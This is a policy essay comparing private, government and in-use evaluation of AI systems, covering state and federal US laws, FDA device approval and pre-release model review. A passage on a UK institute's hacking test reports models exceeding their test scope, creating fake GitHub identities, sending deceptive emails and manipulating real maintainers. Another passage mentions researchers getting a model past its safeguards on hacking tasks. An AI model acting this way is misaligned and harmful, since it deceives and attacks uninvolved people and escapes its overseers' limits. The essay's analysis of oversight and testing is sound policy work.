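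Finally, the evaluator publishes a statement of the boundary, the overall result and the limitations. The company and the body that oversees evaluators get the full report. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as evidence for regulators, courts, insurers and buyers, so the evaluation does not itself decide whether schools may use the tutor.

The procedure is still a design. Many of the bodies it depends on, including the one that would assign evaluators to companies, do not exist yet or have no mandate to do this work.

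### Why a result applies to one version and one setting

An evaluator could find the tutor safe in June, and the developer could replace its underlying model in July. The tutor's name, interface and price would stay the same, but a different model would be answering the children. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require a new review after each such update. If the developer released a new model every two months, about six could appear between annual audits.

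A result can also fail to transfer when the code hasn't changed. The sepsis alert described earlier fired for 40 of the 50 patients who developed sepsis and for 160 of the 950 who did not, so one alert in five concerned a patient with sepsis. A second hospital might install it on a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis. If the alert fires for the same share of each group there, it will fire for 8 of those 10 patients and about 167 of the other 990. Only about one alert in 22 will then concern a patient with sepsis, and the nurses will have good reason to start ignoring it.

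For similar reasons, Kalkar and colleagues oppose general certificates for a developer, a model family or a brand. They are right, and I think most statisticians would agree, but doing without such certificates is expensive.

A tutoring company with customers in 300 school districts cannot pay for a separate evaluation in each. Limiting outside evaluation to the riskier uses would reduce the cost, but someone would still have to decide when two schools are too different for one result to apply to both.

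### What the American laws require

Audits under the laws aimed at frontier developers mostly cover the company's procedures. Such an audit can remain useful when a new model comes out, provided the company still follows the same procedures, but a school can't use it to find out whether an AI tutor can teach fractions.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits start on 1 January 2028, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). FMG Law's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*, written before the signing, gives the threshold as $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own safety framework.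 The law provides for civil penalties but gives private citizens no right to sue, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

California does not require anyone to hire an evaluator. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating verification organisations. An early version, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave developers a strong reason to use these organisations, because a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a lawsuit but does not decide it. This protects injured people if a certification was careless, but gives companies less reason to seek an evaluation.

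From 2029, a companion law will require anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits in California to be registered with the state, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors.

Connecticut is trying a small voluntary programme. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) has allowed the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five organisations and has ordered an evaluation of the pilot. Virginia has commissioned a study of the idea, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

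| Measure | Who is covered | What the evaluator checks | Who designates the evaluator | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Auditors that want state designation; no company has to hire one | The risks of an AI system or model | The Government Operations Agency | No set penalty; a court may take the audit into account |
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | People and firms that sell or conduct AI compliance audits | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | Nobody; auditors register with the same agency | The client gets a report; the law's own sanctions are for auditors who break its rules |
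| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted pilot) | Companies that volunteer an AI system | Risks, measured against state standards | The Department of Consumer Protection | The company goes without the supporting evidence that verified companies can use in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Nobody; the developer hires a competent, financially independent auditor | Publication of results; civil penalties for violations of the Act |
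| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Nobody; the developer hires a competent auditor with no financial interest in it | Publication; fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the framework |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (proposed) | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | The Department of Commerce licenses evaluators; the developer chooses one | The developer must respond to recommendations; the government may suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent |

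### The two audits in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have a compliance audit every year. Very large developers would also need a report from a licensed IVO at least every six months. The Department of Commerce could order extra assessments at any time, for example after a serious incident. Summaries of the bill differ on how often audits take place because it creates two kinds. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions the annual compliance audit and describes the IVO's work only as "ongoing assessment", while Kalkar and colleagues list an assessment twice a year.

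The annual audit is a kind of verification, with the developer's framework as the specification. A developer can pass by following an undemanding framework, and SaferAI's review found that most frameworks committed developers to little. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should help. The six-monthly assessment is closer to validation, because the IVO has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

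Under the FRONTIER Act's odd definition of "good enough", a developer must reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model will probably bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. No evaluator can currently tell a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 3% chance, so two competent IVOs could easily disagree. Under this definition, a private company must also decide how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product. Kalkar and colleagues would leave such decisions to lawmakers and regulators.

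If a report is unfavourable, the IVO sends it to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that answer. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the government a response that includes this opinion, and publish the report with any permitted redactions.

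After that, the bill becomes weaker. It allows fines for developers that refuse to hire an IVO, deny it access or fail to respond, but includes no specific fine for rejecting a recommended repair. The Department of Commerce might add a duty to make repairs when it writes its rules. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent, and this seems the most important change to make. As the bill stands, a developer could promise to repair a serious weakness next year, and the IVO could do little more than record its disagreement in the opinion that the developer forwards to the government.

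The bill would also bar states from adding new requirements that frontier developers undergo third-party audits for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among the bill's targets, so Congress could override the first state audit mandate before any audit takes place.

### Whether evaluators would compete on leniency

Competition among evaluators may not improve evaluations when developers pay for them. A developer may prefer an easy evaluation, and evaluators who want its business next year have a reason to provide one. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another. The government had designated these agencies, so official approval of evaluators is not enough to prevent the problem.

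Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can answer that it makes leniency risky for IVOs. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair, which the developer then failed to make. An IVO that suspects a fault therefore has a strong reason to report it in writing.

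This works only if somebody discovers the inadequate safeguards. If a lenient IVO approves a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is about a 90% chance that it can collect fees for ten years without a catastrophe. The government would have to recheck the IVO's work to catch the problem, which the bill allows but does not require on any regular schedule. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. Small evaluators might refuse the work without this protection, but it means the main risk to a lenient IVO is losing its licence.

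Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent administrator, rather than the company being evaluated, choose the evaluator. Evaluators would submit their plans to the administrator, who would compare technical quality before price. The company could still object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest. Evaluators would then compete to satisfy someone who wants faults found. The oversight body would also recheck a random sample of their work, and the results would affect future assignments.

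The existing measures do not go this far. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its evaluator. California's SB 813 bars an IVO from accepting a fee that depends on the result, but an evaluator on a fixed fee still wants the next contract. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bans them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. The leniency objection is therefore stronger against these measures than against private evaluation in general.

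The small size of the market makes the problem worse. Few companies meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold for very large developers, so an IVO that offends one client may lose much of its income. Kalkar and colleagues also report that qualified evaluators are scarce and often share professional and social circles with the developers' staff. The bill does provide for annual reports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, on whether the market is competitive and independent.

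### Catastrophes and everyday harm

Kalkar and colleagues also complain that current designs concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophes. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A medical chatbot that delayed treatment for one patient in each of a thousand hospitals could injure more than 50 people without causing any single incident that meets this definition.

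One reply is that evaluators are scarce, so they should start where mistakes are hardest to reverse. A developer may be unable to compensate the victims of a catastrophe, while an ordinary customer can sue or buy something else. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents found IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses, where harm could be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was too weak. The FRONTIER Act would also leave states free to regulate how hospitals, employers and others use AI.

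This is a good argument for the order in which to build the system, but frontier developers are not the only ones whose products can cause severe harm. A family that wrongly loses its place in a queue for public housing may find that hard to reverse too, and may never learn that software was involved. California's and Connecticut's laws can cover such software, but neither requires an evaluation, and the companies most likely to volunteer for one are probably those that expect to do well.

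Outside evaluation of everyday systems seems practical. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried a method on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed the people responsible for each stage, from the leaders who wanted the system to the staff who monitored it, and examined data, models and test results. They scored each system against a list of good practices and recommended improvements. The method worked in both organisations and found problems specific to each system, and six outside experts gave it mostly encouraging reviews. However, the researchers were testing their own method, on only two systems, and did not measure whether their recommendations improved either system for the people it affected.

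## The case for testing and approval by government

Even the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private evaluators, leaves the government with the power to suspend a model. Supporters of government testing want officials involved earlier, before a dangerous model reaches customers.

### What only a state can do

A developer can release a model even after a private evaluator gives it a bad report. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out that AI companies can also limit what their outside evaluators see and can stop using them. A legislature can make it illegal to release a model without approval, so that a company that ignores a bad result risks prosecution as well as embarrassment.

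A state can also compel developers to provide evidence. If a developer withholds its records, a private evaluator can only report that it did so, but a regulator with the power to approve products can refuse approval until it receives them. In the United States, it is also a crime to lie to federal officials about what the records contain.

Some tests require secret information. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and American law restricts much of that information. Intelligence agencies also know which computer systems hostile states are trying to enter, and how. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to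 replace government reviews.

Finally, voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk on their behalf, but they have no say over an audit firm. AI seems to matter to voters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

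People who call for "government testing" may want officials to do any of three jobs: review the developer's evidence, run their own tests, or decide whether the product may be released. For the sepsis alert, officials would read the vendor's study, try the alert on a fresh set of patient records, or decide whether to forbid its sale. An agency can do one of these jobs without the others, and most existing agencies do.

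### Reviewing the company's evidence: medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience approving AI products before they go on sale than any other American agency. The manufacturer runs the studies, and FDA reviewers read them, ask questions and decide whether the device can be sold. The agency rarely tests a device itself. The evidence reviewers can demand depends on which of three main routes to market the device takes.

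Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and if its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer must then also show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests and software documentation are often enough. For an AI program that reads scans, the manufacturer typically adds a test on stored images, so it may never have to try the program on patients awaiting a diagnosis.

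The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The manufacturer has to show that the device's benefits outweigh its risks under certain controls, which the FDA then applies to later devices of the same kind. IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy without a doctor reading the image, took this route in 2018. Its maker tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The program correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. A study like this answers much of Mukundan and colleagues' objection to relying on old photographs, because it uses the cameras, staff and patients of ordinary clinics.

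Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the highest-risk devices, such as those that keep patients alive. The manufacturer has to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, and resemblance to an older product is not enough. Very few AI devices have gone through this route. On any of the three routes, a manufacturer can also ask the FDA to authorise certain later changes in advance, under a predetermined change control plan.

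Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated*, examined 521 authorised AI medical devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%). Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices and stated that there had been none for 218. Of the 505 studies, 41 were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before following the patients, and 12 were randomised.

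Authorising AI medical devices on weak evidence has probably led to some recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that more testing before sale would have caught some of the faults. However, studies missing from a device's public summary may still be in the FDA's confidential file, and a program that only measures the width of an artery on a scan may not need a trial.

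The FDA has the power to refuse devices, a skilled staff and decades of practice, yet it still lets through many AI devices that nobody has tested on patients in a prospective study. The main reason is the standard Congress set. Under the 510(k) process, a reviewer has to ask whether a new device, such as a sepsis alert, resembles an older one, and so cannot easily insist on proof that either helps patients. Anyone who wants an "FDA for AI" would therefore have to specify the required evidence as well as the agency. The 510(k) comparison would be a particularly poor model for frontier AI, where a new product matters because it can do things its predecessor could not.

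### Running the government's own tests

The United States and Britain both have public laboratories that test frontier models. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models before release since 2024, as the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes in arguing that the arrangement should stay voluntary. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations.

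Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A released model will usually refuse to help someone break into a power company's network. The refusal shows a tester that the safeguard worked once, but not what the model could do if somebody got round it. CAISI can first measure that ability in the version with reduced or no safeguards, then test how hard the safeguards are to defeat. An outsider with an ordinary account could not test the two separately.

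CAISI also tests models that anyone can download, even if their developers have no agreement with it. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, in the National Law Review, reports that in May 2026 CAISI judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, and that in July it found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Officials need estimates like these, preferably from a source independent of American companies, to judge how much a delay would harm those companies.

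Since then the laboratory has become less useful to the public. AP reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The laboratory, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the laboratory's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people AP spoke to feared that politics would influence the laboratory's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention.

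The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023. In July 2026 it tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, the institute gave the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, and they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real programs. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours, but did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test targets to real ones.

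The public learned something important because a government laboratory ran the test and disclosed what happened. But the test also exposed strangers to attack, and the institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring that would have been useful during the test. A public laboratory can make the same mistakes as a private one, so it needs someone to check its safety too.

The American and British government laboratories need developers' consent to test unreleased models. Neither can demand a model or stop its release, so a developer that expected a bad result could decline to take part. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers over the providers of general-purpose models.

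### Deciding on release: the events of 2026

For most of the history of AI, no American official decided whether a company could release a model. This changed within a few months after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had made a leap in hacking ability. President Trump declined to sign a first draft of an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to review new models. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical version that allowed 30 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

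Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, leads the development of a classified benchmark for models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. However, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the benchmark as scaffolding for a compulsory system, because such a system would need a way to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

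Ten days later, before the benchmark existed, the government stopped a release. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly got Anthropic's Fable 5 to do hacking tasks that its safeguards were supposed to block. On 12 June the Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. This account comes from the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

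A senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the Amazon researchers had shown and defenders routinely did such work. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government published no finding, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

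On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies normally publish their rules, so the next company could not look up what it would have to do.

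The legal basis was shaky too. Under export law, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, never the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that when the Commerce Department explained its rules in 2016, it said that merely potential access was not a release. The department could reply that foreign laboratories copy models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, since the export rules do not treat finished software as released source code just because a determined engineer could reverse-engineer it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the directive.

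The next company, OpenAI, limited its release without waiting for a letter. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the government had asked for this, but that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

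The government completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline. On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but they did not publish it. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers models that are closed (the public can't download them), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit employees' access. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

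The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government told the group that all 30 relevant records were exempt, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes what remains unknown about the framework in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article for the legal publication Lawfare. He asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute, the most active public laboratory, could lose its early access to American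 models and have to start testing them after release.

Whether all this amounts to licensing depends partly on how the word is defined. Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the steps together created a licensing regime, though no single one did, because every developer now knows what happened to Anthropic. Critics on the right saw it too, and one of them, writing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would become an involuntary approval system. The administration can point out that OpenAI agreed to its request and that the order creates no duty to ask for permission, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its two best products in one evening is hardly free to refuse.

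### A bill to make review compulsory

Gottheimer would replace this improvised system with a legal duty. He introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, the Department of Commerce would write the rules for covered models in coordination with the Department of Defense and the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

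The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

This bill would give the NSA all three jobs. The agency would review the developer's evidence, could examine the model itself, and would largely decide whether the model could be released. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, an earlier proposal by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make the Department of Energy responsible for compulsory testing and would apply to developers whose systems exceed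 a set amount of computing. A company can easily check a computing threshold in advance, but the threshold can miss a small model that is unusually dangerous and include a large one that isn't.

### Delay

The usual objection to government approval is that it would slow American companies while their Chinese competitors kept releasing models. On 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard.

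A 30-day review would hold developers back less than it might seem. A company's customers would always be a month behind, but the delay would not grow, because the company could develop the next model while officials examined the last. CAISI estimates that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, so a month's delay would use up between an eighth and a sixth of the lead in models on the market. Sixty days would use up between a quarter and a third, which is a serious loss, and judging by Kimi K3, the lead may be shorter than CAISI estimates. Part of the review could also overlap with the developer's own final tests.

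A review that bars staff from using the model would slow the company's own research, so it would delay the next model as well as the release of this one. Barring staff reduces the risk of damage inside the company before release, but lawmakers should count the slower research separately from the delayed release.

Gottheimer would limit delays with a deadline, after which a developer may release the model without a completed review. This protects companies from an agency that never replies. But if the agency had too few testers, models would be released without a completed review, and Congress could weaken the law just by cutting the agency's budget. The agency could reduce that danger by reviewing the riskiest models first, though a developer with a dangerous model would still benefit from a long queue.

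### Political control and secret criteria

A government that can block a product can also use that power for other purposes. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The James Madison Institute, on the other side of politics, similarly argues that a checkpoint designed with good intentions becomes a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

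The June episode is a real example of this worry. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, in a separate dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* observed that this history made it hard to tell whether the government was acting on safety or trying to crush a company it disliked. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But because the government published no finding, an honest official would have had no way to prove that the action was legitimate.

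Supporters of a law requiring government approval can reply that the government can abuse its power more easily without one. It switched off two models with a letter in June, when no licensing law existed. The Atlantic Council proposes that Congress require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government suspends a model already in public use. The government would have to send the finding to the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. Courts could then compare the finding with the law.

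Limits of this kind have an older precedent in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before their release only if the censor decided quickly, went to court promptly to enforce a ban, and carried the burden of proof. If the courts come to treat a model's answers as protected speech, a law on AI approval may need similar limits anyway.

The Atlantic Council would also divide the three jobs between agencies. CAISI would evaluate models, the export-control office could restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI, and the government's cyber-defence agency would supply information about threats. This seems better than giving all three jobs to the NSA. Under the June order, the NSA's director helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*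 (2026) warns that this leaves nobody outside the agency in a position to catch a mistake. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have staff with security clearances and take no money from the developers. The Gottheimer bill would at least have Commerce write the rules that the NSA applies.

Even if the work is divided, companies will want to tell CAISI less if what they say can lead to a ban. The Atlantic Council proposes basing the threshold for review on something other than voluntary disclosures. A law compelling disclosure would also help, but officials would probably still hear less about the half-understood problems that engineers now mention informally.

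Some secrecy is unavoidable, because attackers could learn what to try from a published test of hacking ability, and developers could train for it. But the thresholds that trigger a review can still be public. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable and compares them with encryption software. For decades, export rules specified the encryption key length at which controls applied, so companies could work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods classified. AI has no measure as simple as key length, but the government could publish a list of tasks, such as breaking into a defended network without human help. A commentator at Semafor suspected that the framework was secret because it did not contain much yet. If so, that is a reason to publish it and ask for help.

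### Large companies and open models

Approval systems tend to favour companies that can afford to comply. A large developer can keep a team of security-cleared staff and a secure computing site ready for every review, while a start-up with forty employees might have to set up both for a single model. Informal systems also favour large companies, because officials consult the firms they already know. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies were present when the White House explained its framework, and that smaller laboratories feared customers would start to prefer "government-approved" models.

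A threshold based on capability would exempt most small companies from testing, since few of them build the most capable models. Public criteria would let the rest check their own models without needing an invitation to the White House. The government could also pay for secure testing facilities, as it partly pays for the FDA's reviewers, so that companies without their own would not face higher review costs. These measures would reduce the advantage of large companies, though official approval would still be worth more to a company that sells to banks than to one that gives its models away.

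Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. According to Axios, the framework leaves them out and includes an assurance that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The omission may help small developers that want to avoid the review, or hurt them if customers want the label. For safety, open models need the review more than closed ones do. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off on the evening the letter arrived, but nobody can recall an open model from the thousands of computers it has been copied to, so a review has to come before release to prevent the harm. An American law could require that review of American developers, but not of Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, whose open models are among those that worry Washington most.

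## The case for evaluation where the system is used

Developers, private evaluators and government laboratories usually test a system outside the setting where it will be used. Some researchers, many of them in medicine, think the decisive test is the one done in that setting, such as a hospital ward or police station, however carefully anyone tested the system before. Because conditions there change, they also want the buyer to keep repeating the test.

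### The argument from medicine

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (Nature Medicine, 2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues object to how researchers usually test medical AI. Researchers validate a model internally, then externally on one or a few datasets, and are then supposed to study whether it is useful once doctors have it. They rarely do this study, so the external validation ends up as the last check before use.

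They argue that external validation is not good enough for that role. Researchers tend to pick datasets they can get, which may not represent the hospitals that will buy the model. Many models also use inputs that depend on how a hospital works as well as on how ill its patients are. The sepsis alert that waits for a late blood test, for example, might fire hours earlier in a hospital that gives every patient that test on admission. Youssef and colleagues write that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. Whether an alert helps anyone also depends on what the nurses do when it fires, and nobody can learn that from another hospital's records.

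Proponents of local evaluation would have each hospital validate a model on its own past records before switching it on. The hospital would then run the model in silent mode, recording its predictions without letting them influence care, and staff would later compare the predictions with patients' outcomes. These data would be used to adjust the model, and the hospital would repeat the validation for as long as it used the model. Software companies already follow a roughly similar practice called "machine learning operations". After criticism of the Epic Sepsis Model's local performance, its vendor announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

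Local validation is a useful addition to external validation but a poor replacement for it. A hospital choosing among ten sepsis alerts can't run all ten silently for three months, so it needs results from elsewhere to draw up a shortlist. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes the more moderate position that validation should match how widely a tool will be used and how much harm its mistakes could do. Local tests may show that a tool works in one hospital, but a tool meant for many hospitals needs testing across them. Tuning a tool for each hospital also adds to the testing. A vendor that tunes its alert for 200 hospitals has 200 slightly different versions, and each hospital has to retest its own on patients whose records were not used in the tuning.

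Still, it seems right to evaluate a system where it is used. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time, so one good result cannot establish that a model will work in a new hospital, or in the same hospital five years later. *From bedside to bench* agrees that researchers have to repeat validation as patients and care change, but warns that validating a tool after deployment has its own difficulties. One is that a useful alert changes the outcome it predicts. If nurses treat a patient as soon as the alert fires, and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. This is a good reason for a hospital to do its silent test before any nurse sees the alerts.

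### Looking across many users

When a hospital validates its own alert, it doesn't learn how the alert performs at other hospitals. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments fill this gap for language models by collecting three kinds of information: which industries and products use a model, what people do with those products, and what harm follows. Connecting the three is the important step, because it would let an official who sees a harm trace it to a particular use of a particular model.

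In hiring, for example, an employer might find that its program for screening CVs is slightly biased against certain names, and decide that the bias is tolerable in a single company. But if most employers in a city use products built on the same model, one employer after another will reject the same applicants. An official with usage data from many companies could notice this, while each employer would see only its own applicants.

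Stein and colleagues would start by asking companies for simple figures, such as how much each industry uses a model and how often products give it a web browser. They point to older examples of monitoring that worked at least partly. The FDA tracks the effects of drugs after they go on sale, and adds warnings or withdraws a drug if necessary. Accident investigators have helped cut transport deaths sharply, though only in rich countries. These precedents are encouraging, but some harms from AI, such as an unfair rejection letter, are much harder to notice than a plane crash.

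Privacy and commercial secrecy would also make it harder for governments to find out how AI is used. People type personal information into chatbots, and companies don't want competitors to learn which industries are buying their products. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be no company that could report the use.

### How a sound result stops holding

The simplest reason to evaluate a system where it is used is that the patients there differ from those it was developed on. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images. Seventy did worse on data from elsewhere than on the original data, and the scores of 21 fell by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The studies date from 2015 to early 2021, so the figures are out of date.

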